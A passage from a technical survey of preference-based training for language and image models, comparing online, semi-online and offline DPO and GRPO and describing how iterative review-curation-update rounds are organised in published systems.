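Offline DPO improved on the starting model but scored lowest of the trained models on every test. In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. On Arena-Hard, the run that refreshed every 10 updates ($s = 10$) scored 7 points lower than online DPO, but with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the three refresh intervals scored within 1.3 points of one another. Online DPO scored higher than online GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard, so neither loss was consistently better online.

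The starting model generated the pairs for the offline run, so the run fell behind because the pairs became outdated as the model changed during training, not because they came from another model. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' experiments on shuffled data.

In the mathematics experiment, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept it frozen, so the newer reference may account for part of their gain over offline DPO. In the chat experiment, every DPO run kept its reference frozen and offline DPO still fell far behind, so fresh data must have helped on their own there.

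The choice of loss can still affect results when the training data are sampled from the current model. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained chat models from the Llama and Qwen families to reason before answering. They compared PPO, GRPO and a version of DPO that sampled its pairs from the model being trained, and GRPO gave the best overall results.

### What older samples save and what they risk

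With a larger $s$, the generator can answer more problems in parallel before it needs new parameters. At $s = 100$ and 64 problems per batch, it can answer 6,400. Each DPO update also uses only two answers per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole GRPO group. The time saved depends on the implementation.

A long interval is riskier when there are few prompts. In the chat experiment, 100 updates were about three passes through all 1,000 prompts, and Lanchantin and colleagues found training at that interval too unstable.

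Frequent refreshing doesn't guarantee stability either. In mathematics, online DPO with a frozen reference model sometimes collapsed into very short answers. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, so the preference pairs may have taught the model to be brief. Next-token entropy also fell sharply in every mathematics run with fresh samples, under both DPO and GRPO, and an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this.

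However, fresh pairs may remove the need for an imitation loss on the chosen answers, a common safeguard that MPO uses. Adding such a loss brought no benefit in the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen answers had not become much less likely during training, so the loss had little to correct.

GRPO can also learn from older samples, but less easily, because it compares the current policy with the one that generated them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that with very old rollouts, the usual clip removes many tokens from the update and accuracy levels off early. A looser clip speeds up learning at first, but training later collapses. The collapse starts with tokens from failed outputs that have already become unlikely under the current policy. The old rollouts still contain useful information, but it is hard to use without destabilising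 training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that GRPO's basic update has a natural off-policy interpretation.

### GRPO with a group of two

The similar results are less surprising given how closely the two losses are related. Suppose that $k$ of $G$ outputs succeed and the reward is 1 or 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the GRPO update for that prompt is

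$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for successes and failures. In the chopsticks example, with one success in eight, the factor is 0.33. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over all pairs of one right and one wrong output, of which this group contains seven.

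In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reduced the group to two outputs, the minimum. If exactly one output succeeds, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the group acts as a preference pair that the model generated itself. The group has no effect if both succeed or both fail.

DPO's gradient contains the same difference between a better and a worse output as GRPO's, but weights it differently. With a group of two, GRPO gives every mixed pair a weight of 0.5 before clipping. DPO's weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen output more than the reference does. Like a preference pair, a group of two also ignores how far apart the two scores are, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.

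In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training with groups of two rollouts retained 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of 16, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

Small groups lose the extra weight that large groups give to rare successes. If the policy succeeds 12.5% of the time, a successful output is paired with a failure 87.5% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.875, compared with about 2.65 in a large group. The outputs in a pair also all get the same score more often than those in a larger group, which slows learning. *F-GRPO* (2026) reports that on mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B reached a pass@1 of 36.2% with groups of two and 39.2% with groups of 32. But pass@256 was higher with groups of two, at 75.0% against 70.1%.

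For larger groups, the two methods are related but not equivalent. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) proved that GRPO cannot be rewritten as DPO, because GRPO's treatment of a pair depends on the rest of the group. Suppose two images score 1 and 0. On their own, they have advantages of +1 and −1. If the group also contains images that score 2 and 3, the first two images' advantages become −0.45 and −1.34. GRPO now makes both less likely, although DPO would still favour the better one.

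### A DPO-style loss for groups of images

For image models, a DPO-style loss has the further advantage of not needing Flow-GRPO's random denoising steps. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DGPO, which avoids them by comparing denoising errors on finished images, as Diffusion-DPO does.

DGPO works as follows:

1. The current model generates a group of images for one prompt with an ordinary deterministic sampler. The images differ because each starts from different noise.
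2. A reward function scores them, and the method computes advantages in the same way as GRPO.
3. The method adds noise to the finished images and measures $\ell_i$, the policy's denoising error on image $i$ minus the reference policy's error on it.
4. Training minimises a single loss for the whole group.

With constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i\,\ell_i\Big)$$

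Good images have positive advantages and bad images have negative ones, so the loss falls when the policy denoises good images better or bad images worse. The advantages sum to zero, so the normalising constant $Z$ cancels here too. For a group of two images with different scores, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the formula becomes the Diffusion-DPO loss.

DGPO, like Diffusion-DPO, needs only one noise level per update. Like Flow-GRPO, it generates its training images in about ten steps, which leaves them slightly blurred. It doesn't train on the lowest noise levels, because there the model would learn to copy the blur. When those levels were included, accuracy at rendering text fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse.

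The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same starting model as Flow-GRPO:

| Reward in training | Before | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object composition (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text in the image | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore, a preference model | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO trained about 20 times as fast as Flow-GRPO overall and nearly 30 times as fast on GenEval. On DeQA, which was not part of the reward, it scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO after each of the three kinds of training.

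Another experiment, on rendering text in images, varied both the data and the loss. When all the training images came from the reference policy, DGPO improved on the starting model but did clearly worse than when trained online. DGPO also beat Diffusion-DPO both online and offline, so the loss still mattered with fresh data. In language models, using whole groups helped less. When Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of right and wrong answers, the results hardly changed.

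### Old pairs inside an online loop

Teams that train online can still use an existing preference dataset. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add pairs from such a dataset to every online update. Their method, HPO, is unrelated to HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples to DPO.

In each round, HPO generates two answers to a prompt and has them judged. It then minimises the DPO loss on all the new pairs so far and a random selection of old ones. An extra term steers the model away from answers like those it has already explored. HPO uses the old pairs to identify which parts of the space need less exploration.

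Bose and colleagues prove how many new comparisons this can save when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. In the worst case, a purely online or purely offline method falls short of the best policy by at least an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. HPO's shortfall after $T$ online comparisons is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of independent directions in feature space that the old data barely cover. If the old data leave 25 of 100 directions uncovered, the bound is half as large as without that data, so reaching a given bound takes a quarter as many new comparisons.

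The theorem assumes that judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the best policy, with bounded log-ratios to the reference. It doesn't require the old data to include good outputs, because even comparisons between two poor answers can help determine the value of a feature.

The bound omits constants and logarithms, including a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If total rewards lie between 0 and 5, that factor is about 22,000. The theorem therefore shows that HPO needs fewer new comparisons in principle, but not how many fewer it would need in a real run. Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation with 500 possible answers. They gave it 500 old comparisons, too few for offline methods to do well. With the same total number of comparisons, HPO came closer to the best policy than the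 purely online and offline methods.

This is an argument for combining the two kinds of data, but not for separate stages, because HPO uses both in every update.

### Research agents trained offline

The opposite way to simplify training is to leave out the online stage. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *OffSeeker* for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Online training is expensive for such agents because every attempt involves many searches. In a trial with GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Large bursts of searches also risked failures or rate limits at the search provider.

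They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 33,000 filtered solutions from stronger proprietary models. The resulting model then made several attempts at each task, and another model scored them. The team paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. One round of DPO on these pairs produced the final model. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of similar size, is the closest rival in their comparison:

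| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each model leads on three benchmarks, so OffSeeker is competitive with an online-trained agent. However, it had reached most of its performance before DPO, which added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

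Gains from online training vary widely among the other agents in the comparison. Reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. DeepDive-9B's score on the Chinese BrowseComp fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents differ in their base models and training data, so the figures don't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. A fair test would train copies of the same supervised model with DPO and GRPO.

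Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but this seems to leave out the searches made while generating the pairs. Producing the 21,000 pairs takes at least 21,000 attempts. At the rates they assume for other agents, 15 searches per attempt and $1 per 1,000 searches, those searches would cost about $315, nearly as much as the GRPO trial. The advantage of the offline approach is that a team pays for the searches once and can reuse the pairs.

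OffSeeker uses a fixed set of preference pairs that came from the same model that DPO then trained, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs. It therefore shows that a single batch of the model's own attempts can be useful, but not that comparisons of other models' outputs would have worked as well. Sampling new attempts from the final model and repeating the DPO stage would make the method iterative DPO.

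### When two stages are worth the trouble

If outputs take little compute to generate and a reward function can score them immediately, a single online or semi-online run is the simpler choice. A second stage adds another loss to tune, another reference policy to choose and the risk of undoing what the model learned in the first. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this last problem when they trained on two tasks in sequence. Training on mathematics and then on chat left the Math500 score at 33.3, below the model's 47.4 before this training. A single run that mixed both tasks scored 57.3, close to the 58.7 from training on mathematics alone, and did slightly better on chat than training on chat alone.

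Slow human labelling is a good reason to separate the stages. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs used up to 1,500 batches of 32 prompts, or 48,000 pairs. Du and colleagues' annotators took ten days to label 9,788 pairs of videos, so at that speed 48,000 pairs would take about seven weeks. If the model were refreshed after every update, training would also have to wait for the annotators 1,500 times. Refreshing it every 100 updates would require 3,200 labels at a time, which would take a little over three days. That schedule is practical, but it already amounts to a series of offline stages.

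The compute needed for rollouts is another reason to use two stages. In the four-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 experiment, an offline warm-up followed by GSPO matched the performance of GSPO alone in 41% of the GPU time. Semi-online DPO might save as much GPU time without a second algorithm, but none of these experiments compares the two approaches using equal compute.

Sometimes a team can instead remove the expensive part of a rollout. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train an image generator with iterative DPO alongside an agent that searches the web for facts and reference pictures. They published 159,027 stored search sessions, so other teams can replay the searches without paying for them again. The model can then generate new images from the stored results, but the collection has no results for new searches.

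Two stages are also useful when a program cannot reliably score part of the goal on demand, such as the pacing of a video. The team can train directly on human comparisons in the offline stage and use online training only for the qualities that a program can check.

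## How a cycle of exploration, review, curation and offline update is organised

When human judgements cannot keep pace with training, developers can work in rounds. The current model generates outputs and reviewers judge some of them. The team then turns the judgements into a training file, updates the model offline and starts again with the new model.

### Early rounds with chat models

Developers trained chat models this way before DPO existed. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes iterated online RLHF. People compared answers from the newest models, and the team added these comparisons to its existing ones, trained new reward models on the mix and used them to train new policies. The team worried that reinforcement learning would make the model's answers more alike, leaving later rounds with less varied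 data. The final reward model scored answers from the iterated models higher than earlier answers. But the iterated model had about 20% more data and better settings than the model from a single run, so iteration can't explain all of its lead over that model.

According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the process about once a week. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth version, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it to imitate the one a reward model scored highest. The team later added PPO.

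Meta switched to preference pairs for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

### The steps of a round

| Step | Input | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | Known faults and typical requests | Training prompts and test prompts | What to practise and what to hold out |
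| Sample | Training prompts, current model | Several outputs per prompt | How many samples, and from which models |
| Sort | Outputs, automatic scorers | Groups by score and disagreement | Which outputs need a reviewer |
| Review | Selected outputs | Verdicts and corrections | Whether people or a model should judge |
| Form pairs | Verdicts | Candidate pairs | How large a gap each pair should have |
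| Filter | Candidate pairs | Clean pairs | Which duplicates and side differences to remove |
| Mix | Clean pairs, older data | Training file | How much old data to keep |
| Train offline | Training file, current model | Candidate model | Which reference policy to use |
| Evaluate | Both models, test prompts | Comparison | Whether to release or reject the candidate |

Suppose a team wants to improve the image model that draws normal hands 40% of the time. The counts in this example are invented.

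### Prompts and samples

The team writes 1,200 prompts for images that show a hand. It sets aside 200 for testing and generates eight images for each of the other 1,000, or 8,000 in total.

Reviewers' time is well spent on prompts about known weaknesses. As Llama 3 improved, Meta's team made its prompts more complex to target areas where the model lagged. But a dataset made only from such prompts has no examples to protect the model's other skills.

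Sampling more outputs per prompt makes it more likely that the set includes both a good and a bad one, but uses more compute. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building preference data for language models from four answers per prompt. *BEACON* (2025) compares always sampling sixteen answers with an adaptive method that starts with three and adds one at a time until a stopping rule is met or there are sixteen.

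The samples can come from more than one model. For each Llama 3 comparison, annotators saw answers from two models, which could differ in training data and method. Using several models makes the samples more varied, but some of the answers then have faults that the model being trained doesn't have.

### Sorting and review

Two automatic checkers score every hand. By the average of the two scores, 600 prompts produced both normal and malformed hands, 100 produced only normal ones and 300 produced only malformed ones. The two scores differ widely on 400 images.

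For Llama 3's fine-tuning data, Meta's team also had two measures of quality that often disagreed, one from a reward model and one from Llama itself. The team kept an example if either measure rated it highly, because this found the most good examples in an internal test. The rule also lets in every example that one measure overrates. Asking people to settle the disagreements is slower, but they spend their time on the images for which the automatic scores are least reliable. Both checkers can make the same mistake, such as approving an image in which a hand is hidden in a pocket, so reviewers should also see some images on which the checkers agree.

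The team sends its reviewers the best and worst image from each of the 600 mixed prompts, along with the 400 disputed images. Two people review each of these 1,600 images, for a total of 3,200 reviews. The team then uses the verdicts on the disputed images to retrain the checkers.

The 300 prompts whose images all have malformed hands have no image to mark as chosen. For 100 of them, an artist repaints the hand in one image, and the team pairs the repaired version with the original. Similarly, Llama 3's annotators sometimes improved the text answer they had chosen, and the edited answer then ranked above both originals. Editing takes longer than choosing, but it provides a good output when the model has produced none.

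### Best against worst, or closer pairs

The reviewers confirm a normal hand and a malformed one for 480 of the 600 mixed prompts. The pair for each of these prompts consists of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, a common choice that *LLM-jp-4* also uses.

A wide gap makes the label more reliable. *Llama 2* reports how often a reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators, depending on how strongly the annotators preferred one answer:

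| Annotators' rating of the chosen answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

The reward model did little better than chance on the closest pairs, and human annotators also agreed less often on similar answers. For Llama 3, Meta's team discarded pairs in the two categories of weakest preference, both for DPO and for training the reward model.

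*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ways to choose training pairs for DPO on image models. Four images per prompt give six possible pairs. DPO learned fastest and reached the best result when it used only the pair with the largest difference in ImageReward score. It learned slowly from pairs with small differences, and using all six pairs gave results in between.

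However, the highest score in a group is partly due to luck. If a checker's errors and the images' true quality follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the top image's lead over the mean score is error. Reviewing the highest- and lowest-scoring images removes some of these mistakes. The best and worst images also tend to differ in many ways besides the hand, so the model may learn from the wrong difference.

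In *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*, Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds of DPO to train a small model that writes advice for a larger one. The advice takes several forms, such as a summary of the task or a warning about likely mistakes. Pairs with two different forms teach the small model which form to choose, and pairs within one form teach it to write that form well. Similarly, a close-up paired with a wide shot teaches the image model about framing, while two close-ups teach it about hands. The best pairs for the team's purpose therefore have similar compositions and clearly different hands.

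A team can also measure which score gap between paired answers suits its data. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests this with seven answers per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring and five at or near fixed distances from the mean score. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the 21 kinds of pair these answers form.

### Duplicates and differences that predict the label

Some incidental differences between accepted and rejected images recur throughout the file. For example, if malformed hands are easier to spot in close-ups, the rejected images will contain more close-ups, and the model can lower its loss by drawing hands smaller. It might stop drawing hands if images without visible hands count as successes.

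In text, the usual problem is length. *LLM-jp-4* excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Such a limit removes extreme cases but not a consistent bias. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, every pair would pass, and length would still predict every label. Checking the whole file is better. If the size of the hand alone predicts the chosen image much more than half the time, the team should remove or rebalance some pairs.

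Near-duplicates get too much weight in training, because fifty almost identical waving hands count fifty times in the loss. Meta's team grouped similar dialogues, ranked the dialogues in each group by quality and difficulty, and kept only those that were not too similar to ones already selected. But strict deduplication hides how common each fault is, and a frequent fault may deserve more weight than a rare one. Cho and colleagues instead capped the number of pairs of each type and balanced the types of advice among the chosen outputs.

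A strict quality filter can also remove the hardest prompts. When Meta's team kept only code answers that got full marks from a model judge, benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

In the example, filtering and mixing leave the following file:

| Change | Pairs |
|---|---|
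| Confirmed pairs from mixed prompts | 480 |
| Repaired images with their originals | +100 |
| Near-duplicates | −60 |
| Clear differences in framing, lighting or style | −70 |
| **New pairs** | **450** |
| Older pairs on faces, lighting and other subjects | +150 |
| **Training file** | **600** |

### Older data and the reference policy

Training only on new outputs can damage skills that the new prompts don't exercise. The third version of Llama 2 was trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

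At the other extreme, a team can add each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes. If every round adds 450 pairs, new pairs make up 50% of the file in the second round but only 10% in the tenth. By then, many of the old rejected images will show faults that the model no longer has.

For Llama 3, Meta's team trained the reward model on all its comparisons except those with similar answers, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This division is sensible because a reward model has to score many kinds of output, including old faults that might return, while DPO works better on pairs that resemble the current policy's outputs.

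The reference policy also determines how far the model can move over several rounds. In the earlier calculation with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy draws normal hands 83% of the time. A second round with that policy as its reference raises the share to 97%, the same as one round with $\beta = 0.25$. A second round with the original reference leaves it at 83%. Refreshing the reference lets improvements accumulate, but the penalty no longer measures total drift from the original model. A team that refreshes it therefore needs to compare later models with the original as well as the previous one.

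The offline update often includes safeguards. Meta added an imitation loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, and left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both answers of a pair, so the DPO loss pushes their probabilities up and down at once. When they were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

### Evaluation and release

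Both models now generate four images for each of the 200 test prompts. Reviewers who don't know which model made which image find normal hands in 40% of the old model's images and 48% of the candidate's. If the 800 images per model are independent, the 95% margin of error on this 8-point difference is about 5 points. With 100 images per model, it would be about 14 points, too wide to show that the candidate is better.

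The team has to separate test data by prompt, because if images for the same prompt appear in both training and test data, the test partly reflects training on that prompt. *Llama 2* reports holding out 1,000 comparisons from each new batch for testing, which kept its reward-model tests up to date. A fixed test set makes results from different rounds directly comparable, but after many release decisions the team may have adapted its choices to that set, so it is safer to use both kinds.

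Testing only on prompts that the old model has just failed is also a mistake. A model that succeeds on a prompt half the time will fail four attempts in a row about 6% of the time. If the team collected the prompts where this happened and tested the same model again, it would succeed about half the time and appear to have improved greatly without any training.

Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much improvement it requires and how much loss it accepts elsewhere. If the update targets hands, the comparison should include faces, lighting, prompts without people and the share of images in which the requested hand is visible. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in use, and the team can reuse the pairs with a different mixture or different training settings.

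### Four published loops

Recent loops share this general shape, but most don't train on preference pairs. The exception is the system for open-ended questions described in *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Mano Technical Report* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describe agents that operate a computer through its screen. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to call software tools.

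| Loop | How new data enters training | Offline update | Online update |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | Answers written with a hint are chosen over answers without one | DPO on preference pairs | GRPO, for the model that writes questions and hints |
| UI-TARS-2 | A check sends attempts to different training stages | Imitation | PPO |
| Mano | People correct successful attempts that contain errors | Imitation, then GRPO on stored attempts | GRPO |
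| LoopTool | A judge corrects labels, and a generator writes variants of failed tasks | None | GRPO against the corrected labels |

**G-Zero** uses online exploration to find questions, and offline training to improve the answers. A model called the Proposer writes a question and a hint. For a request to write a resignation email, the hint might recommend thanking the manager for specific experiences. A second model, the Generator, answers the question without the hint. The Proposer's reward is based on how much less likely this answer becomes once the Generator sees the hint:

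$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ is the hint, and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the answer without the hint. If the hint lowers their typical probability from 0.50 to 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.22. Penalties discourage long hints and questions that resemble others in the batch. GRPO trains the Proposer on this reward while the Generator stays frozen. The Generator then answers new questions with and without hints, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answers. The reference policy for DPO is a copy of the Generator made at the start of the round.

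The aim is to find gaps in the Generator's knowledge, on the assumption that a helpful hint changes an answer most when the Generator lacks the knowledge in the hint. But $\delta$ measures only how much the answer changes. A hint to answer in French would change almost every token without making the answer better, and no reviewer checks that the hinted answer deserves to be chosen. Huang and colleagues prove that the method can approach the best policy, but the proof assumes that wrong labels do limited damage and that the questions provide enough exploration. It also assumes training on all pairs collected so far with one fixed reference policy, unlike the published algorithm.

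Before DPO, the curation step discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, along with repetitive answers and pairs in which the chosen answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one. In the first round with Qwen3-8B-Base, this reduced 1,824 raw pairs to 730. The filter is compatible with the advice to choose pairs with a clear difference in quality, because $\delta$ measures how far the hint shifts the model's predictions, and a pair can show a clear improvement while staying close to what the model would normally write. Filtering by $\delta$ made little difference to the average score, which was 34.96 with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half.

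| Model and test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average | 33.95 | 34.96 | 35.43 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 7.19 | 11.36 | 12.40 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.94 | 9.07 | 8.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average | 42.77 | 43.08 | 43.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.12 | 23.88 | 27.86 |

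The loop raised average scores slightly without human labels or an outside judge, though four of the seven scores in each average come from the same instruction-following test. The Proposer's hints changed answers more in the second round than in the first, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the Proposer kept finding new weaknesses. It may also have become better at writing hints that change answers.

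**UI-TARS-2** sorts whole attempts at computer tasks instead of pairing them. In each cycle, the newest model generates attempts, and a validation function marks each as good or not. Good attempts go into supervised fine-tuning and the rest into continued pretraining, an earlier stage with broader and less polished data. The team then retrains the model through the stages in order, ending with PPO, but repeats continued pretraining less often than the other stages.

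Annotators also supervise attempts in progress. At each step, the current model proposes actions and its reasoning, and an annotator accepts a proposal or replaces it with a better one. This corrects mistakes in situations the current model actually reaches, which recorded human demonstrations may not contain. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of tasks on real websites, reinforcement learning in the last cycle raised the score from 83.7 to 88.2. This gain measures the value of the online stage. Measuring the value of sending weaker attempts to pretraining would require a comparison with a model trained without those attempts.

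**Mano** adds human correction after the online stage. Attempts with every step right go straight into the data for imitation. If an attempt succeeds despite some wrong steps, a language model drafts corrections, and human experts review and revise them before the attempt goes into the same data. The cycle ends when gains on a validation set become small.

Zhao and colleagues report scores after each training stage on OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 computer tasks. The seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.1 to 32.7 with imitation, to 33.7 with offline GRPO and to 41.6 with online GRPO. The offline stage added little because the model had already learned almost all it could from the existing attempts, while online attempts provided more varied data. The experiment supports the use of online exploration, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human correction or show how much each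 further cycle adds.

LoopTool most directly compares repeated rounds with a fixed dataset. Each task has a reference tool call, and GRPO gives a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. After each round, the model attempts every training task once. When its answer differs from the reference, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the answer, the reference, both or neither is wrong. If only the reference is wrong, the model's answer replaces it. Qwen3-32B then writes new variants of the tasks that exposed an error.

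Every round trains on 18,304 tasks. In the second round, 36% were new variants, 31% were unused tasks from the original collection, 23% were tasks the model had been uncertain about, and 10% were earlier failures or corrected labels. By the fourth round, new variants made up 45% and unused original tasks 8%.

On BFCL-v3, a test of tool use, the original Qwen3-8B scored 65.2 in the team's own run. Its score rose to 71.2, 73.0, 74.3 and 74.9 over the four rounds of training, with each round adding less than the one before. A model trained for the same number of rounds on the original collection alone stopped improving by the second round and declined after the third. The 32-billion-parameter model that had generated and judged LoopTool's data scored 69.3, lower than LoopTool's final model.

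The fixed file had uncorrected labels as well as no new tasks, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately:

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| Without checking labels | 71.30 | 72.61 |
| Without new variants | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| Copies of failed tasks instead of new variants | 72.38 | 73.43 |
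| Randomly chosen mastered tasks instead of uncertain ones | 72.31 | 73.50 |

Without label checking, the second round improved on the first by 0.1 points instead of 1.8. Uncorrected errors do more damage in a loop than in a single run, because a wrong label also becomes the starting point for new variants. Judging two existing answers is probably easier than writing a correct one, which may explain why a judge with a lower test score could still improve the labels.

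## What repeated rounds improve and what they damage

LoopTool's gains shrank with each of its four rounds, which suggests that a longer loop might soon stop improving the model. *CharacterFlywheel*, a Meta study by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), covers many more rounds. It describes 15 versions of a chat model that Meta built between March 2024 and March 2025. The model generates replies for AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta wanted people to use these characters more.

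### A year of rounds on one chat model

The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to the public. A typical round had these steps:

1. The team gathered conversations with the current model from its own testers and from public use.
2. Annotators compared alternative answers, marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. The team trained reward models on all the comparisons collected so far.
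3. Models generated several answers to each selected prompt. The team kept the highest-scoring answer if its score passed a threshold, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these answers together with safety, image and general data.
4. A small DPO stage made urgent corrections to safety and style.
5. Online reinforcement learning raised the reward model's score, at first with a DPO loss and later with GRPO.
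6. After offline tests, the team compared the new version with the one in use for seven days, usually on 10% of traffic each.

The DPO pairs came from safety data, image requests and Llama 3.1's existing preference data. The team applied most of what it learned from users through the fine-tuning examples and the reward models instead. The study is therefore good evidence about repeated rounds, but weaker evidence about whether offline preference training can teach a model what developers learn from users.

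The curation rules kept popular content from dominating the data. After removing private and unsafe material, the team grouped conversations by meaning and discarded near-duplicates. It required at least 10% of the samples to be opening turns, because first impressions matter. No character could supply more than 3% of the samples. The team also balanced languages, regions, users' purposes and conversation lengths. It dropped comparisons in which the two answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers by those features.

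In an experiment with three annotators per pair, reward models trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs. Both reached about 71% accuracy on a test set of unanimous pairs, up from 67% before training. On a test set with single verdicts, however, training appeared to bring almost no improvement because the labels were too noisy. Extra reviews are therefore more useful in the test set than in the training set, at least for a judgement as subjective as this one.

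### What improved, and what got worse

The team measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is total activity divided by the number of active users. If three users send 50, 10 and 0 messages, depth is 30. A version that attracts more casual users can therefore lower depth without making anyone chat less.

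The table shows how much each public version changed engagement compared with the version in use. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The win rates are how often the reward model rated the new version's answers higher than the old version's, on prompts from testers and from users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, testers' prompts | Win rate, users' prompts |
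|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions improved both depth and breadth. Their detailed figures support this for depth, but V8's breadth was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Four versions clearly improved both.

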